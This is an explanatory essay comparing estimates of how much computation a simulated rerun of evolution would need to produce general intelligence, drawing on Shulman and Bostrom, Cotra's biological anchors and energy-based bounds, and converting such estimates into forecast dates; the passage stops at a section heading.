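# How long simulated evolution would take to produce general intelligence, compared with compute-based AI forecasts

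## What is being estimated, and how a compute figure becomes a date

Simulated evolution means running variation and selection on computers until generally intelligent programs appear. General intelligence here means the ability to match humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Natural selection produced it on Earth without a designer, and several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to estimate how much computation that took and when computers could match it. Their estimates range from about 1e40 to 1e60 operations (1e40 is a 1 followed by forty zeros). Other forecasters start from the measured growth of modern AI: the computation used by the largest systems, the money companies spend on it, and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Both groups calculate a date by dividing a gap in computation by a rate of growth.

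The unit of computation here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A computer that sustains 1e16 FLOP/s for a year, which is about 3e7 seconds, performs roughly 3e23 FLOP. Some older papers write the speed as FLOPS, and a reader who mistakes it for a total will underestimate a year-long computation by a factor of about 3e7.

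### A short history of the argument

The computer-vision researcher Hans Moravec observed in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that birds, bats and insects had shown heavier-than-air flight to be possible long before people managed it. He thought animal intelligence likewise showed that AI was possible, especially because intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and squid. He argued that AI lacked computing power. He compared this to flight, which is very hard with too weak an engine, while "with enough power anything will fly". He estimated that the computers of his day had about a millionth of the power of the nervous systems they were supposed to match, and thought electronics could close that gap in a decade.

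One can accept the existence proof without the claim about power, and an early reader disputed only the claim about power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is in a file with the initials JMC, probably those of John McCarthy, whom Moravec thanks in his essay. The writer saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also suspected that existing computers could already do it if programmed well enough. If he was right, hardware alone was the wrong basis for a forecast.

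Two years later, Moravec (1978) stated the general principle behind the flight comparison in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He held that if our technology cannot build a device, we should not expect to find it in nature, and that if we do find it in nature, designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". Taken literally, this was false in 1978, since nobody could build a living cell. Adding "eventually" makes the claim plausible, but then it gives no date.

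The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do so, we can probably produce human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the bottleneck was software, so he did not base these figures on hardware trends. He also noted that a sceptic could reply that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that we could never duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

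Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the question of luck in 2012, and their paper is still the most careful statement of what the argument assumes. Chalmers replied to them and his other commentators in the same journal debate, in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He wrote that a rerun need not copy the whole history of evolution, only some process similar enough to end in an intelligent system. But he took the worries about complexity and luck seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a "secondary role", behind the argument that we could emulate a human brain directly.

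Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) turned the idea into a numerical forecast. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, which is slightly different from general intelligence. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a project could afford that much. She based the first estimate on six hypotheses drawn from biology. One of these, the evolution anchor, sets the requirement equal to all the computation animal brains have performed since the first neurons, with a median of about 1e41 FLOP. She gave it only 10% of the weight, and her overall median date was about 2050. A later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio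 Anchors?*, credits the report with foreseeing the present boom but judges a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. It says the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Two versions of the evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second premise hides a choice. One can infer from evolution's success that the problem is tractable and leave the method open, or one can propose to repeat evolution's method on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated the two. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty, and it runs roughly like this:

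1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

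Shulman and Bostrom accept the opening premise and are willing to grant the last. The work lies in between. "Non-hard" has a specific sense here: a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and on most planets with life such intelligence also develops. The opposite scenario is one in which workable designs are so rare that, in their illustration, only one life-bearing planet in 1e1000 ever gets there. That intelligence evolved here does not by itself tell us which scenario we live in, since in both of them everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. (This is an observation selection effect.)

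Premise 3 has a different weakness, which is that blind search finding a design does not by itself show that engineers would find one. Engineers have foresight, can learn from failures and can borrow ideas, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Without it, the premise comes close to assuming its conclusion. Someone optimistic enough about engineers does not need the evolutionary argument at all, because engineers that good could solve even problems that blind search could not.

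Shulman and Bostrom's argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces premises 3 and 4, the appeal to human cleverness, with a claim about hardware. An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate solutions and scores each one with a test called the fitness function. It keeps the better candidates, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. The hardware claim is that we will soon have computers fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, as much cumulative optimisation as natural selection applied in our own past. They conclude that we could then evolve systems with human-level intelligence.

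Scoring candidates usually takes most of the compute in such a run, so the total is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to score one. Shulman and Bostrom note that a plausible test of intelligence has to simulate a brain's development, learning and thinking. They therefore count neurons rather than organisms. Most organisms are microbes, which have nothing to simulate that bears on intelligence, and the compute goes to simulating nervous systems.

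Of the two arguments, only this one specifies an amount of computation, so only this one can yield a date by arithmetic. However, one of its premises is open to challenge. Shulman and Bostrom found that the computation for a straightforward rerun of evolution would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, unless clever search greatly reduces the amount needed. They had no estimate of that reduction, so they fell back on the argument from problem difficulty, which has no numbers. Both arguments fail if premise 2 is false.

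### What an evolutionary figure can stand for

People use figures like 1e41 FLOP for different purposes. Some use them to estimate how much computation nervous systems performed on the way to humans. Some use them to estimate how much computation an engineer would need to run a comparable process and get intelligence out of it. Others treat them as an upper bound and infer that no route to general intelligence, evolutionary or not, should need more.

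Let E be the computation evolution used, R the computation needed to rerun evolution and produce general intelligence, and M the least computation needed by any method. M cannot exceed R, because a successful rerun is itself a method. A sound estimate of R is therefore an upper limit on the computation general intelligence requires. But the biological counts estimate E, and R could be larger than E.

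E itself depends on a convention. Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so anyone estimating E has to decide how many operations it takes to imitate a neuron, and that number depends on how much biological detail they think matters.

E and R differ for several reasons, which have opposite effects. Much of natural selection acted on traits that an AI engineer can ignore. Shulman and Bostrom mention the molecular machinery that powers cells, which a computer running on electricity does not need, and the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Even where intelligence helped animals, the benefit had to outweigh the drawbacks of a larger brain, such as needing more food and maturing more slowly. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using progressively harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom think large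 computational savings are almost certainly possible, but they could not tell whether these might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Evolution had the physical world to work in, but a simulation would have to compute bodies and surroundings, which a count of neurons leaves out. How much computation this adds depends on how realistic the surroundings must be. Shulman and Bostrom argue that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and they concede that the project would be hopeless if it required complete microphysical accuracy.

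Luck can raise the price as well. Suppose a full rerun of an Earth-like history has probability p of ending in general intelligence. The expected number of attempts is then 1/p. If s is the fraction of evolution's computation that remains after the savings, and V the cost of the environment for one attempt, the expected cost of a rerun is

R = (s × E + V) / p

If p is near one and the environment takes little compute to simulate, R is well below E, so E is a safe upper bound. If p is one in a thousand, success takes a thousand times as much compute on average. If p is one in 1e1000, E is useless for estimating R. Researchers do not always take these conditions into account. Shulman and Bostrom call their total an upper bound, but they assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve, which keeps p high, and they count only nervous systems.

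According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that all six of her biological hypotheses greatly underestimate the compute required. The summary describes the date when someone could train one enormous model as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI, since people may find cheaper routes first.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky uses the figure as a loose upper bound. On Cotra's projections, by 2100 a project could afford as many computations as all animals in history combined. Karnofsky would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and he put the chance that it will at about two in three. He acknowledges that the method treats computing power as the only major obstacle, which it probably is not, because someone also has to set up the trial and error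 so that a system gets a huge number of attempts at the right task. His confidence therefore rests partly on the eighty years researchers would have to solve such problems. Without an assumption that they will be solved in time, an upper bound on the computation needed does not give an upper bound on the date.

### From FLOP to years

Given a compute requirement, meaning the number of FLOP that a particular method needs to produce general intelligence, the conversion is short:

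years = log10(requirement / largest run today) / orders of magnitude gained per year

The logarithm is the number of factors of ten between today's largest computation and the required one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method needs 1e36 FLOP, the largest run today uses 1e26, and the affordable total grows by half an order of magnitude a year. The gap is then ten orders of magnitude, and the wait is 10 / 0.5 = 20 years. If the method needs 1e41 FLOP instead, the wait is 30 years, so an error of a factor of 100,000 in the biological estimate moves the date by a decade. Halving the growth rate doubles the two waits to 40 and 60 years.

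The faster compute grows, the less a disagreement about how much is required changes the forecast date. Shulman and Bostrom, who framed the problem as counting doublings in computer performance, used a rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, or about one doubling every two years. At that rate, the twenty orders of magnitude between 1e40 and 1e60 take about 134 years. At half an order of magnitude a year, they take 40 years.

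The growth rate combines cheaper computation, larger budgets and better algorithms, which Cotra projected separately. Their effects multiply, so their yearly gains in orders of magnitude add. For example, 0.1 from prices, 0.2 from spending and 0.2 from algorithms would give the 0.5 used above. The formula uses a constant rate, but the actual rate could change. Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and once spending reaches that cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy.

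Algorithmic gains belong in the calculation only if they reduce the compute that the method in question needs, and only if they are counted from the same year as the compute requirement. A better way of training neural networks does not necessarily reduce the compute needed to simulate a worm and its environment, so a growth rate measured on today's AI systems may be too generous for a rerun of evolution. The formula also gives the year in which somebody could afford to start the run, and the run itself takes additional time. More machines shorten an evolutionary search only up to a point, because a program can test many siblings at once but has to wait for one generation's scores before it can breed the next.

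## Counts of the computation done by animal brains

Estimating E, the computation evolution used, requires three inputs: how long nervous systems have existed, how many neurons or animals were alive at a typical moment, and how many FLOP/s a computer needs to imitate one of them. Multiplying these gives a total in FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons, while Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counted worms. Their published results are in different units, so the numerical overlap between them doesn't show that they agree. The neuron figures, 1e31 to 1e44, are speeds in FLOP/s, while the worm figure, 1e41, is a total in FLOP. The 1e31 also seems to be an arithmetic error.

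### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom allow a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. Starting the count with nervous systems is a judgement. They cite Shane Legg's view that the insights an AI engineer needs lie in the structure of nervous systems, but also Eric Baum's view that some of the relevant developments came earlier, because the organisation of the genome gave evolution a useful way to represent designs.

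Shulman and Bostrom start their neuron count with insects, which they estimate number 1e19. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, and most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They deliberately err on the high side by assuming that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 1e24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals, copepods (small crustaceans) and other animals, for a total of 1e25. Before agriculture, humans accounted for less than a ten-millionth of this total, since there were fewer than 1e7 people with under 1e11 neurons each.

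Very simple models of a neuron need about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, needs 1.2 million. A multicompartmental model, which divides the neuron into many sections and calculates each one separately, adds three to four orders of magnitude. A model that treats a group of neurons as a unit could need only 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, two to three orders of magnitude less than the very simple models.

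Shulman and Bostrom then compress the billion years into a run of one year, so the computer has to work a billion times faster than life did. The speed it needs is 1e25 neurons, times the cost per neuron, times 1e9. Multiplying that speed by the 3e7 seconds in a year gives the total:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
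| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2e6 | 1e40 | 4e47 |
| Multicompartmental | 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 | 1e43 to 1e44 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

The upper end of the printed range, 1e44 FLOP/s, follows from these inputs, but the lower end should be 1e34 rather than 1e31. A lower end of 1e31 would mean that a neuron needs only a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps the three orders of magnitude for the models that need the least compute were subtracted twice.

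The error weakens Shulman and Bostrom's case that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. They start from the K computer, then the fastest in the world at 1e16 FLOP/s. At their rate of growth, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude, almost exactly enough to get from 1e16 to 1e31. With the corrected figure, the gap is 18 orders of magnitude and takes about 120 years to close, so a century would fall about 20 years short.

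*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and also arrived at roughly 1e19 animals, within a factor of two. However, more than 95% of the soil arthropods are mites and springtails, which are tiny and are not insects. Ants living outside trees number only about 5e16. Older insect totals probably included mites and springtails too, according to Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*. The new total is tentative because the sampling leans towards rich countries and seasons when arthropods are abundant.

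One can rebuild the neuron total from such counts. Suppose that mites, springtails and copepods have 3,000 neurons each, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's remark about small insects. If the remaining soil arthropods, at most 5e17 of them, each have as many neurons as a fruit fly, land arthropods have about 8e22 in total. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in a table that Reducing Suffering reproduces, put marine arthropods at 1e20, which adds 3e23 neurons at 3,000 each. They put nematodes, the tiny roundworms that outnumber all other animals, at 1e21, which adds another 3e23 at about 300 each. Fish would add only 1e22, even if each of the 1e15 in the table had ten million neurons.

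The rebuilt total is about 7e23 neurons, roughly 14 times lower than 1e25. Shulman and Bostrom meant to err on the high side and apparently did. My assumed 3,000 neurons could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the choice of neuron model can change the compute estimate by a factor of ten billion.

### Counting worms

Cotra starts from the time animals split off from the other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), since nearly all animals have neurons. The online database TimeTree dates the split to about 6e8 years ago, or 1.9e16 seconds. She rounds this to 1e16 seconds, though a few lines later she describes the same span as about a billion years.

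She used nematodes to represent the animals alive at a typical moment. She took a population range of 1e20 to 1e22 from Reducing Suffering's page and settled on 1e21. She assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, noting that the well-studied species *C. elegans* has some 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Together the worms would perform 1e21 × 1e4 = 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds.

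To justify using nematodes to represent all animals, Cotra compared them with humans, at the other end of the scale. Seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes. But the human population was far smaller for most of the past, while animals with tiny nervous systems were probably about as numerous as they are now. With Shulman and Bostrom's pre-agricultural population of under 1e7, humans would have performed less than 1e22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Cotra inferred that the average ancestor was tiny and performed very little computation.

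The worm population is the best-measured input in either count. In *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther report 4.4e20 nematodes in the world's surface soils, excluding the sea floor. Densities vary widely, from a median of 44 worms per 100 grams of dry soil in hot deserts to 2,695 in tundra in the samples from *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition*. The global figure is still within about half an order of magnitude of the one Cotra chose. Nobody has a comparable census for the past 600 million years, so both counts project modern populations backwards.

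Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP is close to the 3e41 FLOP that Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give with their least demanding neuron model, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so the nematodes in Cotra's estimate have 3e23 neurons in total, at roughly 33 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom count about thirty times as many neurons, but their least demanding model uses about a thirtieth as much compute per neuron, so both estimates come to 1e25 FLOP/s. If Shulman and Bostrom had used Cotra's FLOP/s per neuron, their total would have been 1e43 FLOP.

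### How many FLOP/s a brain needs

Cotra's 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain comes from work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
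- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation to set a ceiling.
- The communication method uses the rate at which signals travel within the brain. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method and found it plausible that somewhere between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

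Cotra cites Carlsmith's estimate that a human brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each receiving a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. The bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation, 1e13 FLOP per second, therefore corresponds to about 1 FLOP per signal, and the top, 1e17, to about 50.

These are estimates of how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. They are neither measurements of what the brain computes nor the minimum any machine would need. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, says that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

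Carlsmith's range can be used to check the neuron models. A human brain has about 1e11 neurons, so 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model is at the top of that range. Simulating a human brain with the most detailed multicompartmental model would take about 1e21 FLOP/s, which he thinks is probably more than enough. The top of Shulman and Bostrom's range therefore matters only if a rerun of evolution has to copy the biology of each cell, rather than produce the same behaviour.

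A human neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, while a *C. elegans* neuron has about 25. If a brain's computation is proportional to its number of synapses, an estimate of FLOP/s per neuron based on the human brain is far too high for small animals. Cotra's estimate for *C. elegans* works out to 1.3 FLOP/s per synapse, which is within the range of 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse for a human brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s.

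When compute is scaled by synapse count, Carlsmith's plausible range puts Cotra's total between 1e39 and 1e43 FLOP. An error in the compute per synapse does not average out across species, because it raises or lowers every animal's contribution together. Errors in population counts are different, since an underestimate of the number of copepods may offset an overestimate of the number of mites.

### Changing one input at a time

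Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others unchanged. Cotra's count starts from 1e41 FLOP, and Shulman and Bostrom's starts from 3e44 FLOP, the total for very simple neurons.

| Input changed | New value | Total (FLOP) | Change in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cotra: 1e41** | | | |
| Time span, without rounding | 1.9e16 seconds | 2e41 | +0.3 |
| Time span, a full billion years | 3e16 seconds | 3e41 | +0.5 |
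| Worms, surface soils only | 4.4e20 | 4e40 | −0.4 |
| Worms, low end of her source | 1e20 | 1e40 | −1 |
| Worms, high end of her source | 1e22 | 1e42 | +1 |
| Cost per worm, if a human brain needs 1e13 FLOP/s | 100 FLOP/s | 1e39 | −2 |
| Cost per worm, if a human brain needs 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e6 FLOP/s | 1e43 | +2 |
| Cost per worm, if a human brain needs 1e21 FLOP/s | 1e10 FLOP/s | 1e47 | +6 |
| All animals in the rebuilt total, at the worms' cost per neuron | 7e23 neurons | 2e41 | +0.4 |
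| **Shulman and Bostrom: 3e44** | | | |
| Time span | 6e8 years | 2e44 | −0.2 |
| Neurons alive at once, rebuilt total | 7e23 | 2e43 | −1.2 |
| Cost per neuron, groups as units | 1 FLOP/s | 3e41 | −3 |
| Cost per neuron, Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2e6 FLOP/s | 4e47 | +3.1 |
| Cost per neuron, most detailed model | 1.2e10 FLOP/s | 4e51 | +7.1 |

Both counts depend mostly on how much computation it takes to simulate a nervous system. They depend only moderately on the number of animals and hardly at all on the time span. If affordable computation grew by half an order of magnitude a year, going from the lowest to the highest worm population would move a forecast by four years, while going from the least to the most computationally demanding neuron model would move it by about twenty.

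### What the counts leave out

Both counts exclude life without neurons. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate that there are 1e27 single-celled protists and 1e30 bacteria. As an illustration, if imitating a bacterium took one FLOP/s, bacteria would add 1e46 FLOP over Cotra's time span, which is 100,000 times her total. Extending the span back to the first cells would add more.

Whether to count organisms without neurons depends on what an engineer would have to rediscover. Metabolism can be left out, but Baum's point about genomes is harder to dismiss. Someone running an evolutionary algorithm has to choose how a candidate's code translates into a working program, and with a poor choice most mutations may be useless. Natural selection had spent billions of years on its own encoding by the time neurons appeared. An engineer who cannot supply an equally good one may have to simulate part of that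 history. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Baum very roughly estimated that 1e30 to 1e40 creatures have ever lived, and concluded that even this many could not have found humans by brute-force search through the possible genomes.

Cotra notes that her starting date ignores the precursors of true neurons. She adds that for early animals with very few neurons, properly simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system, in which case 10,000 FLOP/s per animal is too low. Her estimate also leaves out bodies and their surroundings.

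Both counts include every second of every animal's life. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test of an animal's competence could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain from birth to death, which would partly offset the omissions above.

### What the counts may wrongly include

Most of the animals in both counts are not ancestors of humans. Epoch AI illustrates this with a tree of life on which the evolution anchor covers many branches, only one of which leads to humans. Cotra writes of the computation "our ancestors" performed, but her 1e21 is an estimate of the number of nematodes alive today. The human brain has inherited nothing that evolved in those worms' nervous systems after their lineage split from ours.

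Removing the other branches could greatly lower the total. If the populations on our own line made up a thousandth of the animals alive at a typical moment (again an invented number), Cotra's figure would fall to 1e38. But an engineer starting from a primitive nerve net would not know which lineage would produce general intelligence, and would have to simulate at least some of the lineages that didn't. Other animals also hunted our ancestors, fed them and competed with them. If their brains are left out of the count, something else has to provide that selection pressure.

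The size of the populations is easier to criticise. Cotra points out that food and space determine how many animals live in a habitat, and she thinks natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Natural selection is also noisy, because an able animal may die by accident and a less able one may survive. Shulman and Bostrom add that in very dangerous surroundings, animals may not live long enough to benefit from a greater capacity to learn. The count includes all these animals, even those whose deaths had nothing to do with how well they thought.

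Cotra also compares evolution with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the computer game StarCraft II. Training AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP. At 3e24 FLOP/s for our ancestors, a third of the rate in her derivation, this equals less than one second of evolution. If computation alone determined ability, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison suggests that evolution's total computation can greatly exceed what a particular skill requires, though a game is much narrower than an animal's life and people designed AlphaStar's learning system.

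### How Cotra adjusted the count

Cotra treated 1e41 as a rough estimate and built a probability distribution from her uncertainty about the time span, the number of animals, the computation in a nematode's nervous system, and how artificial designs compare with brains. She then multiplied it by another distribution for how much more or less computation researchers might need than evolution did. This second distribution has a median of no change, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and a long tail towards smaller amounts.

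The range of that multiplier is much wider than any plausible error in the number of worms, so most of the spread in her curve reflects uncertainty about engineers rather than animals. An exact count of nematodes would barely narrow it. In the terms of the previous section, the curve describes R, the computation needed for a successful rerun, more than E.

She considered moving the centre of the curve below 1e41, since she believed engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly straightforward ways. She kept it at 1e41 partly to keep the report simple and partly to make up for possible omissions, such as DNA and the precursors of neurons. She called this "an easy fudge" and said she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She also expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that the requirement is well above evolution's total, and although she disagreed,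 she wanted the curve to give that possibility substantial weight.

Cotra's remaining reason for not lowering the evolution anchor involved another of her hypotheses, in which researchers train a network somewhat larger than the human brain on tasks whose results take months or years to appear. Her estimate of the computation needed for that training was already fairly close to the evolution anchor. If she had lowered the anchor by several orders of magnitude, simulated evolution would have required less computation than training that network by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors. Cotra found that odd, because the evolution anchor is supposed to describe a world in which our search methods are less efficient than gradient descent. Her reasoning keeps the hypotheses in a sensible order, but it is not evidence about how much computation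 evolution performed.

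## Physical limits and the cost of simulating an environment

The neuron and worm counts include only nervous systems, but an energy budget covers everything in nature, because brains and bacteria both run on energy that comes almost entirely from the Sun. Physicists also know the supply of sunlight much better than anyone knows how many worms were alive 400 million years ago. Converting that supply into an amount of computation requires a figure for the number of operations per joule.

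### Landauer's principle

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed a lower limit on that rate in 1961. Erasing one bit of information, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), requires at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9e-21 joules, so a joule pays for at most 3.5e20 erasures. Temperature makes little difference within the range where life exists. *Proteinoid Computing on Olivine Substrates* gives a rise of only 29% between 0 and 80 °C.

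*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) turns the principle into a general bound on computing speed:

operations per second ≤ (ε × P) / (α × E)

P is the total power flowing through the system, ε is an efficiency factor for how much of that power does useful work, and α is the number of Landauer minimums that one operation requires. E comes from physics, but the other factors have to come from biology, and the energy-based estimates differ mainly because they use different values for these factors.

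### Erdil's estimate

Ege Erdil, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, treated the whole Earth as a computer. His energy budget is 4e24 joules a year, roughly the sunlight the planet absorbs. He began with a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of outer space, into which the Earth radiates its heat. At that temperature the budget allows about 1e47 bit erasures a year. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list the corrections he then made:

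| Reason for the correction | Orders of magnitude removed |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems do not operate at the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |

The corrections total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 1e34 to 1e37 FLOP a year, or 1e43 to 1e46 FLOP over a billion years. Erdil used 1e36 a year, which gives 1e45 in total. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he describes 1e45 as "sufficiently big to be safe", then asks whether luck makes even that too low.

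Only Erdil's temperature correction is settled physics, but one can test the others against the human brain. A human body uses about 100 watts, and the Santa Fe Institute attributes about 20% of that to the brain. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle figure, it performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. Each FLOP then uses as much energy as 7 million erasures at the Landauer limit. Erdil's first two corrections together allow for between 1 million and 100 million, a range that includes the brain's figure.

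A commenter on Erdil's post objected to calling brains inefficient, arguing that a floating-point or synaptic operation consists of many elementary switching steps and that most of any real computer is wiring, which also gives off heat. If this is right, some of the second correction belongs in the first, but their product stays the same.

The share of energy that life uses is easier to check. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, cites an estimate that photosynthesis captures 3,000 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 1e18 joules). This is less than a thousandth of Erdil's energy budget, so the third correction should be about three orders of magnitude rather than two. Winfield calculated that photosynthesis has captured 5.7e30 joules since it began. At the brain's efficiency, this energy would power 3e44 FLOP, which is within a factor of four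 of Erdil's total.

Both totals are upper bounds on what organisms could have computed, since most captured energy goes into growth, movement and keeping cells alive. Cotra's estimate for worms, 1e25 FLOP/s, is well below both. At the brain's efficiency, that much computation would take 2e11 watts, or about 0.2% of the power that photosynthesis captures.

Winfield also estimated a minimum by tracing the human line back through seven stages to single-celled organisms and counting only the energy our ancestors used. He admits that his population sizes, such as 1,000 early hominids and 10,000 early mammals, are little more than guesses. He reports a total of 8,000 exajoules, but the inputs in his table multiply out to about 800, which at the brain's efficiency is 4e34 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The difference depends on how much of the living world humans needed to evolve,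 which Winfield thinks nobody can find out because species shape one another's surroundings.

### A revision that should have gone up

Ahuja and Schmidt wrote their report during a 2023 mentorship programme and later published it as a draft. They thought Landauer's limit was too generous and used the efficiency of a human instead. One version divides the Earth's energy budget by the energy the brain uses per FLOP, which gives 6e40 FLOP. The other divides it by the energy the whole body uses per FLOP, which gives 2e40. They reasoned that both figures should be upper bounds, because an average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than a joule of human food. Both are slightly below Cotra's 1e41, and they suggest that readers who accept the method should lower her upper bound accordingly.

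Those totals don't follow from the method. The Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4e33 joules. At the brain's efficiency of 5e13 FLOP per joule, this gives 2e47 FLOP. At the body's efficiency, which is a fifth of the brain's, it gives 4e46 FLOP. Both results are more than a million times higher than the published totals.

A comparison with human brains confirms that the bound of 6e40 FLOP is too low. Spread over a billion years, it is 2e24 FLOP/s, which is less than Cotra's figure of 7e24 FLOP/s for seven billion human brains. Those brains use about a millionth as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, so a bound based on all the planet's energy cannot be lower than their computation alone. Ahuja and Schmidt's spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, gives the right formula, energy divided by energy per FLOP. Perhaps they entered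 a billion seconds instead of a billion years, which would lower the result by a factor of 3e7. They warned when they posted their summary that it might not be fully fact-checked.

With the arithmetic corrected, their approach gives no reason for an estimate below 1e41. It produces a very loose ceiling, which drops to about 1e44 if one counts only the sunlight that photosynthesis captured over the same billion years. The ceiling also depends on how much computation a brain performs, which is uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives a ceiling between 2e45 and 2e49 when all absorbed sunlight is counted.

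The assumption that nothing on Earth computes more efficiently than a human is also doubtful, because the machinery that builds proteins in cells is more efficient, if building a protein counts as computation. *Proteinoid Computing on Olivine Substrates* puts the energy of one nerve impulse at about 1e-10 joules, tens of billions of times the Landauer minimum. Protein-building machinery uses only about ten times the minimum, according to *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017). *Impedance Matching and the Choice Between Alternative Pathways* gives a higher range for molecular systems, 20 to 10,000 times the minimum.

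### Counting molecules and atoms

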